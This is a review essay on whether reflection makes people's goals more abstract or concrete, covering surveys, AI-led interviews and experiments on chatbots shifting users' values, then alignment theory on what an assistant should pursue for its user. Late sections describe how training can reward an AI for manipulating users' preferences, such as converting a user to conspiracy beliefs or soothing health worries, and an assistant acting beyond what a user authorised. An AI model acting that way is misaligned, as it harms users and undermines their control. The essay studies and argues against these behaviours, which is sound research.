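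The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's views has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications in 2021, with more than 1,000 participants in total. People again reported understanding policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate. Explaining how something works therefore makes people notice what they don't know fairly dependably, but it is doubtful whether it changes what they want. Even in the original experiments, a person who went from strongly to mildly supporting cap and trade might have cared just as much about the climate as before.

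### Judgements that reflection leaves alone

Reflection does not always change people's answers. Some philosophers dismiss surveys about the imaginary cases used in philosophy, such as those for deciding what counts as knowledge, because they think people answer quickly and would revise their answers on reflection. Markus Kneer and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to think harder about such cases, including making them wait, paying them to be accurate and asking for reasons, but none made much difference to the answers.

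The result may not carry over to personal goals, because people have little at stake in these invented cases and may have nothing further to discover about them. Someone who thinks about an invented case for an hour has only the few sentences on the page to work with, whereas a resident who spends that hour thinking about the bypass can remember the noise, her children's walk to school and the price of her house.

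People's answers can also change a good deal when nobody has asked them to reflect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car from killing five others. When the same people answered again a week later, on average 49% of the ratings had changed, and 14% had crossed to the other side of the scale.

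Few of these changes seem to have come from reasoning. When 241 participants answered for a third time, about 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings. People who had changed a rating between the first and second weeks were also more likely to change it again by the third, whereas someone who has found a good reason should usually keep the new answer.

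Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people sometimes changed a moral judgement after reading a strong counterargument, or after noticing that the judgement conflicted with a principle they accepted. Their own study did not ask anyone to reflect, so it can't show how often such changes happen.

It does show how much change in opinion to expect without any procedure. If opinions about roads are as changeable as opinions about runaway railway cars, 14% of residents could switch sides on the bypass within a week without any discussion. Random switches in both directions would mostly cancel out in an average across residents, but that doesn't help an interviewer working with only one.

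In an earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Rehren found that judgements about the dilemmas were about as stable as answers to questionnaires that ask people whether they agree with general moral statements. He had expected the judgements about the dilemmas to be less stable. Hinkle also believed that abstract statements are steadier, and the designers of Patient Priorities Care assume the same. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire answers came from other studies of different people. It also covers only judgements of right and wrong, and a personal goal, such as a woman's wish to see her grandchildren, may well be steadier than her opinion about a moral dilemma, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge.

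## Interviews and guided reflection led by AI

A laddering interview takes about an hour of an interviewer's time, and a deliberative poll takes a weekend. A chatbot can question thousands of people at once and adapt each question to the person's previous answer. Since 2024, researchers have used chatbots to ask people what they want from AI, what they value and why they support a policy. Some have also run randomised experiments comparing people who talked to a chatbot with people who did something else.

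### The magic-wand question

In one week of December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports results from 80,508 participants in 159 countries and 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed list of questions and choosing its own follow-ups. Anthropic had earlier tested the tool on 1,250 professionals.

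The main question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer then asked what the wish would make possible. Anthropic reports that many people first talked about productivity but named other priorities after the follow-up. For example, a wish to automate e-mails became a wish for more time with family. Claude then read the conversations and sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories.

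| Main hope | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to do better work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, well-being, health, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, organisation, less mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income and economic security |
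| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Curing disease, reducing poverty and similar aims |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Knowledge and skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music or books |

Another 1% did not describe a hope.

These shares don't show how large the shift was, because each person has only one category. Someone who began with e-mail and moved to family counts the same as someone who mentioned family straight away. If the categories reflect where people ended up, at most about 11% ended mainly with family or leisure, and some of them may have started there. More than a quarter still wanted above all to work better or build a business. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time somewhere in the interview, so most people who valued it had some other main hope.

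It is also doubtful whether the people who did end with family had moved to a more abstract goal. "Time with family" is a general end, but the quoted answers are often about particular activities. An office worker in Colombia recalled that AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A software engineer in Mexico could now leave work on time to pick up the children from school, feed them and play with them. Someone who goes from automating e-mails to cooking with their mother has moved from a means to a final end, but the new goal is just as concrete as the old one.

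Some of the abstraction came from the analysis. Claude sorted answers such as cooking with one's mother and reading more books under "time freedom". Anthropic then generalized further, concluding that most of the hopes amount to a wish for AI to help people live better. That may be a fair summary, but it would fit almost any wish about one's own life.

One participant published a copy of the interview in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, which shows how the questions moved from everyday tasks to what mattered to the writer. The interviewer first asked what the writer had last used a chatbot for, and the answer was writing code and rewording a social media post. In reply to the magic-wand question, the writer asked for help with researching, organising, planning and thinking, because small tasks kept getting in the way of several side projects. The interviewer then asked "what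 does that free you up to actually do?", and after that, what mattered about the role the writer had described.

The writer's answers became more figurative, but they stayed on work and craft and never turned to family or leisure. The writer wanted to be the conductor of a symphony without having to play every instrument, and to take care over how the work was made. When the interviewer later asked for a specific experience, the writer described adding support for car displays to an app. Rereading the transcript three months later, the writer was surprised at how little these views had changed. This is only one person, who chose to publish, but the case shows that the upward questions did not lead everyone to the same end.

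Two features of the questions could still have produced part of the pattern. Asking about the last use of a chatbot brings a task to mind, so the first wish is more likely to be about one. Asking what a wish would "free you up" to do assumes that the wish saves time, and family and hobbies are obvious uses for spare time. Someone who wanted AI to cure a disease would find the question odd. The interviewer also did not repeat the original question at the end, so a more general answer to the follow-up may not mean that anyone's wish had changed.

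The participants were active Claude users who chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Claude also conducted and coded the interviews, so if it tends to treat productivity as a stand-in for something deeper, it could ask questions that bring out the deeper answer and then code that answer as the person's main hope. Coders from outside the company could check this by reading only the first reply to the magic-wand question from some people and only the last relevant reply from others, without knowing which they had.

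### Turning an opinion into a value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built an interviewer that starts from opinions and tries to find the value behind them, whereas Anthropic's mostly asked about wishes. They tested it on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot, and said what the chatbot should consider in its answer. The questions came from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used on 6 January 2021.

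The researchers define a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might consider whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because it reflects something the person cares about, while the restaurant being open matters only so that the evening can go ahead.

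On this view, a word such as "justice" or "family" is too vague to be a value. Of two people who say they value honesty, one may look for doubts about their own claims and the other for wording that a listener could misunderstand. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, therefore asked people what they paid attention to when they made a choice. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value or a person they admired for doing so.

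The result was a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things for the chatbot to look out for. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", listed moments when a user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the user towards a passion. About 97% of participants finished with a card.

The published transcript of one interview shows how this can go wrong. A Christian woman began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked for a personal story, and she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion then, but that her faith had since matured. After more questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users live by their religious beliefs.

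She agreed, but only for Christians. She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would go against her own. The chatbot said that the card concerned only her own values and asked again, and she gave the same answer. The card shown in the transcript is still more general than the view she stated. It leaves out both that limit and abortion, the subject she had started with.

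Before showing people a card, the system also checked whether someone else had already produced one that seemed to express the same value. If so, it showed them that card instead. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that the shared card represented them well. But agreeing with a well-written card, which may be in a stranger's words, is easier than describing the value oneself.

### What makes one value wiser than another

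Participants then judged other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues consider one value wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. This could be because it clarifies what was important about the old value or balances that value with other concerns.

GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages, which scores a value higher when the arrows pointing to it come from values that also score high.

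In one story, a person who wants to instil discipline in a child decides to spark curiosity instead. The person realises that discipline was only a means to a sense of achievement and growth, and that curiosity can provide this better. The reasoning moves from discipline to the more abstract end it serves, then to a different means to that end. Because discipline and curiosity are about equally abstract, a coder comparing only the first and last values would find no change in level of abstraction.

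Klingefjord and colleagues did not score how abstract the values were, and the other examples are mixed. The map placed "Faith-anchored personal growth", which concerns a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience, above "Religious Adherence". It is less tied to rules but not obviously more general. Others judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints, which is, if anything, the more specific instruction. The definition of "wiser" does not favour either more general or more specific values.

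The cards are more specific than words like "honesty", but the interviewer was looking for specific answers. Asking what someone pays attention to draws out specific answers, just as asking why draws out abstract ones. The cards may also be less specific than they look. The researchers showed people cards from their own scenario and from the other two, and asked which would be wise to use. People picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but many cards may instead be so broadly appealing that they seem to suit almost anything. Including a few appealing but irrelevant cards would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

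After the process, 89.1% of participants felt that it had represented them well. This measures satisfaction, and satisfied people may have kept exactly the views they brought. The researchers also showed people their own value on the map, along with a neighbour that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. Neither result shows that people came to prefer a wiser value to their own.

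An appendix to the paper describes this second result as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That reading is too strong for the question people were asked, because a person can accept that the votes placed their value fairly and still prefer it, as people do when their party loses an election.

The stories are another weakness, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A good writer could probably produce an equally convincing story about a parent who relied on curiosity, saw poor school reports, and then learned the value of discipline. If a majority called that parent wiser too, the arrows would measure the quality of the stories more than the quality of the values. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed. They also ran two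 comparison studies, each with 300 participants, in which people voted on short comments instead of talking to the chatbot. These studies compared how people felt about the two processes, but did not test whether the stories had swayed anyone's judgement. The paper reports no later interviews that could show whether anyone's values had changed.

### Seven minutes before a discussion

Google DeepMind tested an AI interviewer in a randomised trial with two comparison groups, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,465 Americans online and analysed the 391 groups of three in which everyone completed the study (1,173 people). Each group considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, making some people work or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people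 on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public places.

Everyone read a neutral summary and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot about their views. Others wrote down answers to the same basic questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. The rest watched an unrelated video. All of them then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in their groups for ten minutes and rated it a third time.

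The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral. It could ask once about the main reason for a person's view, but it was not to keep asking why. Instead, it could ask "How would this work in practice?" or what the steps in between would be, which is nearly the opposite of the approach in Anthropic's interview.

Talking to the chatbot improved the later discussions. When a language model scored the messages on the Discourse Quality Index, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. Writing alone made no clear difference. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members had started on opposite sides.

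The gain seems to have come from fuller reasons, more attention to counterarguments and more attempts to find common ground, although most of these differences were individually too small to be certain. The part of the index that measures appeals to the common good hardly changed, differing from the video groups by 0.04 standard deviations, so the trial shows no sign of a public-spirited shift. It could have missed a modest one, however, because the language model's ratings on this part correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.31).

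The repeated ratings also show when people changed their minds.

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating in the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against in the seven minutes | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change in the seven minutes, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change over the whole session, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

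By the end, opinions had moved about equally far in all three groups, and in the same direction. The chatbot made some of the change happen sooner, and people who had watched the video caught up during the discussion. Without the video group, the chatbot's effect would have looked larger than it was. More than one in six people changed their rating after watching the irrelevant video, so only about 13 of the 30 percentage points can be attributed to the chatbot.

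Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of what a discussion offers before they had one. This fits the idea of "deliberation within" that Goodin and Niemeyer drew from the Bloomfield jury. But in the trial, the private thinking was also a conversation, with the chatbot, and people who thought alone by writing changed less. Just after writing, their views were also slightly more extreme (by 0.14 standard deviations) than those of people who had watched the video, but this difference had almost disappeared by the end of the discussion.

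One conversation is especially relevant to the claim about abstraction. A participant mildly supported the Medicaid requirement on the general principle that people who want help from the government should be glad to contribute to society. When the chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, the participant could not say, and admitted that the position made sense only when "making abstract arguments". The chatbot then asked how the principle applied if people need to be healthy to work. The participant found the question somewhat circular, since people can't work without health but would lose their health cover without work.

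In the group discussion, this participant said the policy might be unfair to people with health problems, and that the logic was sound but could be hard to put into practice. Their rating fell from 5 to 4. They had moved from an abstract principle to concrete difficulties without giving up the principle.

The researchers chose this case to illustrate what the chatbot could do, so it doesn't show how common the pattern was. They paired it with the case of someone who had only written down their thoughts about the same policy. That person also started at 5 but moved further, to 3, without any questions from a chatbot. All the ratings were of policies, so they can't show whether anyone's goals changed.

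### Three neutral chatbots and a shift towards the self

A chatbot can affect how people rate values even if it never asks about them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults give advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted online. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. An 18-year-old wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours from home, but he paid half his family's rent and cared for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

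Participants took the dilemmas one at a time, in varying order. For each one, they wrote at least 30 words of advice and then filled in part of a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed only the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for five messages or up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed all three chatbots to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value.

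The other 50 people, the comparison group, read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same window. The researchers had produced this text by combining answers from the same three models, and it only restated considerations already in the dilemma. Both groups therefore read AI-written text about the same problem, but the comparison group could not reply.

The questionnaire comes from Schwartz's theory of values. It describes people in short portraits, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the four groups of values into one score:

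personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each group's weight is the number of portraits that measure it. Suppose someone averages 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her personal values average about 4.07 and her social values 4.5, so her score is −0.43. If her self-enhancement rises by one point and nothing else changes, her score rises by 3/7, to zero. Someone who rates every portrait one point higher keeps the same score, because the increases cancel out.

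All the groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the chatbot groups had crossed to the personal side.

| Chatbot | Rise in personal focus, compared with the reading group | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Raw ratings for self-transcendence changed little, so participants did not clearly care less about other people. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

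This is a shift away from public spirit but not a change in abstraction, because achievement and concern for others are both general values. It is about as large as the shifts produced by many of the deliberate attempts to change values that Russo and colleagues reviewed, even though nobody here had been asked to reflect on a value or argue for one.

Rahman and colleagues think the models themselves are the most likely cause, because other research has found that commercial chatbots lean towards the individualist values common in rich Western countries. The dilemmas could also explain the shift. In each one, a person's plans clashed with what people close to them wanted or needed. A longer conversation about that person's options may have led participants to see things from their side. The researchers did not score which side the advice favoured, so this is hard to check. They could repeat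 the experiment with the same stories told by the partner, the stepfather or the younger sibling. If the shift then reversed, the chatbots' own values would be a less likely cause.

The chatbot groups also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma, so part of the effect could come from the extra thinking time. A comparison group that spent those minutes making notes would help to separate the effect of time from that of the chatbot. In addition, participants considered strangers' dilemmas. People might be harder to influence about their own job offer, because they know more about it, or easier, because they would talk about it for longer.

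The advice shows a more direct influence from the chatbots. People's advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The overlap in content words was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. Pasting was disabled, so participants had to type the advice themselves. Someone who reads only a person's final statement of what matters could easily mistake a chatbot's phrase for the person's own, much as participants in the mindfulness experiment mistook recommended goals for goals they had chosen.

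### Why the answers moved in different directions

Different kinds of follow-up questions explain part of the difference between these studies. Anthropic's interviewer asked what a wish would make possible, and answers moved from tasks towards the life people wanted. Google DeepMind's chatbot asked how a policy would work, and in the published example the answers moved from a principle towards practical problems. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot did some of both, asking what good a rule protects and then what a person looks for on a particular occasion. But the questions can't explain all of the difference, because the chatbots in the advice experiment had no instruction to lead people towards achievement.

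Where people start may matter as much. Reflection might simply lead people to add whatever their first statement lacks. Someone who wants e-mails automated has named a means, so the obvious thing to add is the end it serves, whereas a case is the obvious addition to a principle such as "people should contribute to society". Claude users would then seem to become more abstract and people discussing Medicaid more concrete, even though both were filling in what was missing.

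The results could also depend on the subject. People know their own lives well, and can connect a task at work to an evening at home without learning anything new. Most know much less about how Medicaid checks who is eligible, so they are more likely to discover a gap in their knowledge than a hidden goal. With a stranger's dilemma they have neither kind of knowledge, so whatever the chatbot emphasises may influence them more.

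An experiment could separate the effect of people's starting point from the effect of the follow-up questions. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to name one task they want an AI system to do, and the other half to name what matters most to them in life. Within each half, the chatbot would ask some people why and others how. A week later, a different interviewer would ask everyone the same open question about what they want from AI. If the follow-up questions determine whether goals become more abstract or more concrete, people asked why should give more abstract answers than people asked how, in both halves. If reflection instead adds the level of abstraction missing from the first answer, people who started with a task should become more abstract and people who started with a value more concrete, whichever follow-up question they were asked.

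## Choosing what an AI system should aim at for its user

An AI assistant that asks why a user wants something learns the reason for the request, and the request and the reason can call for different actions. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to automate her e-mail. The assistant asks what that would make possible, and she says she wants more time with her family. Because the assistant can send messages and change her calendar, it matters a good deal which of these two statements it pursues as its target.

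The assistant could follow her request as stated or pursue her goal of having more time at home. It could also ask how she expects automation to give her that time. She might reply that routine messages keep her at her desk until seven, but that she would rather answer clients herself. She could then revise her request and check whether the new version would get her home earlier.

| Target | What the assistant does | How it could still fail her |
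|---|---|---|
| The request: "automate my e-mail" | Sorts and answers her messages | Her employer fills the spare hour with another project |
| The end: "more time with my family" | Anything that frees her evenings | It declines the meetings she needs for a promotion |
| The revised request: "answer routine messages so I can leave at six, but leave clients to me" | Only what she has agreed to | She agreed too quickly, or something else keeps her late |

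The revised request is based on the belief that routine messages are what keep her at work, and she can test this. If she still leaves at seven after two weeks, that belief was wrong and she needs a different plan. An assistant that had recorded only the original request would count those two weeks as a success.

### The argument for serving the end

Someone who thinks the assistant should pursue family time could argue as follows.

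1. She already wanted more time with her family before the assistant asked.
2. She will go on wanting it after she has stopped caring about her e-mail.
3. By asking for help, she authorised the assistant to pursue it.
4. The assistant should therefore aim at family time and treat automated e-mail as one possible means.

She almost certainly cared about her family before she opened the app, but that may not be why she wanted her e-mail automated. The assistant's question, like the one Anthropic's interviewer asked, may have prompted the answer. She may just find e-mail tedious, or she may have several reasons and have mentioned only one.

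The assistant could check by asking whether she would still want her e-mail automated if her evenings were already free. If she would, she has another reason for the request, and freeing her evenings by cancelling meetings would leave her with the e-mail she dislikes.

The way the assistant asks can also influence which goal she names. If it had asked how automation might help her career, the same woman might have named a promotion, and an assistant pursuing that would fill her evenings instead of freeing them. A chatbot can influence people this way even when instructed to stay neutral, as happened in the experiment on giving advice.

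### Whether the end outlasts the request

The idea that people's ends last longer than their requests has some support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes abstract values as relatively persistent and cites research in which people kept their goals while switching between ways of reaching them. Participants in the Texas electricity polls similarly continued to value clean air but shifted from favoring wind power to favoring efficiency.

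However, much of the research on values that Kanwal and Tran cite is about whole societies. It shows that people in many countries organise their values in similar ways, but not that one office manager will name the same end next month. Students' ratings of values such as equality changed when they had to give reasons, and people's agreement with general moral statements seems to change about as easily as their judgements of particular dilemmas.

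A goal can also last because it is vague. "More time with my family" could describe what a woman wants when she has a baby, when her father is ill and when her children have left home, but she would need different help each time. A request is also no less important because it is short-lived. Someone who asks for a taxi needs it, even though they will stop wanting it within the hour.

### What she authorised

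An assistant isn't entitled to act on a user's goal just because the goal is old and stable. A roofer knows that his customer wants a warm house, but he can't replace her boiler and bill her for it without her agreement.

The end also doesn't determine which action the assistant should take. The assistant could give the office manager more time with her family by cancelling meetings, finding her a job with shorter hours, hiring a cleaner or moving her closer to work. She hasn't said what she would give up for any of these. Kanwal and Tran mention people who work to support their families and then find that the work undermines family life. For someone in that position, a shorter working week and a higher salary both serve the family, and "time with family" doesn't specify how much income she could spare.

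OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model that carries out tasks should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Under this guidance, an e-mail assistant could choose a folder for a newsletter but should ask before declining a meeting. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should work to understand users' goals and avoid steering users with an agenda. These documents state what OpenAI intends and are not evidence of how its models behave.

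### Fred and the diamond

A user's literal request can be the wrong target for an AI system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the essay that made reflective targets influential in AI safety, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and argues that giving him box A would not really help him.

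The office manager would be in Fred's position if she told the assistant to delete all automated messages without knowing that her children's school announces closures that way. She would be glad if the assistant pointed this out.

Fred would switch from one box to another, and the diamond he wants is also concrete, so his case doesn't depend on people moving from concrete goods to abstract ends. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would also exchange one means for another, simpler one. A designer can therefore want an AI system to serve people's considered wishes without expecting those wishes to be abstract.

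Even when Fred wants something as specific as a diamond, the helper has several options. Yudkowsky's list includes advising Fred to ask for box B, handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these would get Fred the diamond, but he might object to some of them.

Yudkowsky measures the distance between a volition and a person's present view by how hard the volition would be to explain to them. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the volition incomprehensible. He thinks people helping a friend should keep to short distances, because humans are bad at predicting more distant volitions and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He says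 that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that "settles it".

By this standard, the assistant may tell the office manager about the school's messages, but it may not start looking for a new job for her. Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to an extremely powerful AI, which he compares to a genie. He thinks giving Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it would be little better than murder. An e-mail assistant has much less power, so the rule for friends seems the better guide.

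Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should do for all of humanity. The system would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to stop or call a programmer rather than guess when people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory. He also wanted it to be readier to act on a predicted "no" than on a predicted "yes".

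A designer could apply that asymmetry to an ordinary assistant. If the office manager asks it to sign her up for weekend shifts, her remark about family is a good reason to confirm the request with her, but a much weaker reason to cancel shifts she already has.

Yudkowsky used "extrapolated volition" to mean a prediction of what people would want after far more learning and thought than they have had. The office manager's answer to "why?" is not such a prediction, since she has thought about her e-mail for perhaps ten minutes. Yudkowsky had no method for making the prediction and called the procedure "something complicated". He also wrote that he might scrap the whole idea within a year.

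### When neither self is better informed

Fred's later wish is easy to rank above his earlier one because he now knows where the diamond is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that serving better-informed preferences is a partial solution for cases like this. But it objects that people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice and adaptation to what is available, and the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones.

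The office manager might take a new post and gradually come to care more about her work. She has learned no fact that proves her earlier priorities wrong, so asking what she would want if she knew more doesn't tell the assistant whether to serve those or her current ones. Or she might have worked late for so many years that she has stopped wanting evenings at home because they seem out of reach. Her current wish could then be a poor guide to what is good for her, but an assistant that overruled it would be making a serious judgement about her life.

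Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy a user's preferences. They think a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, admits its uncertainty, and avoids carrying preferences from one context into another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best.

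In the e-mail case, the priority of values is a reason to take family time seriously, while the warning about context is a reason not to use a remark about e-mail to make decisions about her career. Together, these standards fit the revised request better than either of the other targets, because the assistant uses the end to improve the request and leaves the trade-offs to her. But the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle every case, since some excellent human assistants would decline a six o'clock meeting without asking and others never would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide on the standards.

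### Systems that change what users want

So far the office manager's wishes have changed for reasons of her own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when the AI system can change its user's wishes. In the paper's opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about health, because this would satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be content with a result that could have horrified her when she first asked for help.

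Carroll and colleagues describe such cases mathematically. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in state θ gives the score R_θ(s, a, s′) when the system's action a takes the world from situation s to situation s′. A standard training method adds up the scores over a series of steps:

total = R_θ(first step) + R_θ(second step) + … + R_θ(last step)

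If θ can change, the designer has to decide which θ to use for each step. One option is to use the person's θ at that step.

An AI system can sometimes score higher by changing what its user wants. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he gives the first one a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Planning fewer steps ahead would prevent this, but not clickbait, which scores well immediately and loses the user's trust later.

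Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Here are five of the eight, applied to the office manager.

| State of mind that does the judging | What the assistant would aim for | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Her state at the start | Automated e-mail, whatever she says later | It may hold her to a goal she has dropped |
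| Her state at each moment | Her satisfaction from day to day | Training can reward changing her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Her state at the end | Her approval when she looks back | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| One "correct" state, such as her extrapolated volition | What she would want on reflection | Someone must decide which state is correct, and pursuing its wishes can still change her |
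| Every state she could come to be in | Results that none of these states rates below doing nothing | It may have to do nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the problem with a "correct" state. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could encourage him, but he would hate being a poet once he became one. If the designers treat his original ambition as correct, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even after he no longer wants to be.

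The researchers chose the numbers in these toy examples, so the examples show that a training method can reward manipulation, but not how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

Asking someone why they want something can change their state of mind, so the analysis also applies to an assistant's questions. Suppose a company trained its assistant on how satisfied users were at the end of each month. Training could then favour questions that led people to goals that are easy to satisfy. If the office manager's goal became "peace of mind", for example, the assistant could raise her satisfaction rating with a few soothing messages, without getting her home any earlier than eight.

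### Reflection on particular cases

One experiment, reported in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), has compared an AI system that helped people reflect on what they wanted with a similar system that did not. The reflective system learns one person's standard for judging an AI agent's behaviour. In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent gather apples and rubbish on a small farm divided into four orchards, one of which belonged to the agent. They had to teach the system what they meant by respectful behaviour.

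1. The system groups similar examples of the agent's behaviour and shows the user the most typical one from each group.
2. The user says whether the agent was respectful in each example, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the user is judging by and suggests others to consider.
4. The user explains which of these matter. If their idea of respect has changed, they go back through the examples.
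5. The system finds the example it is least sure how the user would judge, and asks about it.
6. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on the user's behalf.

To find that example, the system uses the probabilities that the language model gives to the two possible labels:

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

An example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 has an uncertainty of 0.1. The system would therefore ask about the first.

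After the conversation, which averaged about 16 minutes, participants labelled 50 more scenes. The researchers used these labels to check the system's predictions. A second study, with nine people, did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to harm.

| Share of labels predicted correctly | Respect on the farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
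| Language model without the conversation | 59% | 53% |
| Simple neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One simple neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection improved the language model's predictions by 9 percentage points on the farm and 12 on the car dilemmas. The car study had only nine people, so the true gain there could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The neural networks needed 30 labelled scenes per person, while the conversation used four to six examples. With that many labels, the networks did much better on the car dilemmas, where people agreed more. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people differ and the system has few examples to learn from.

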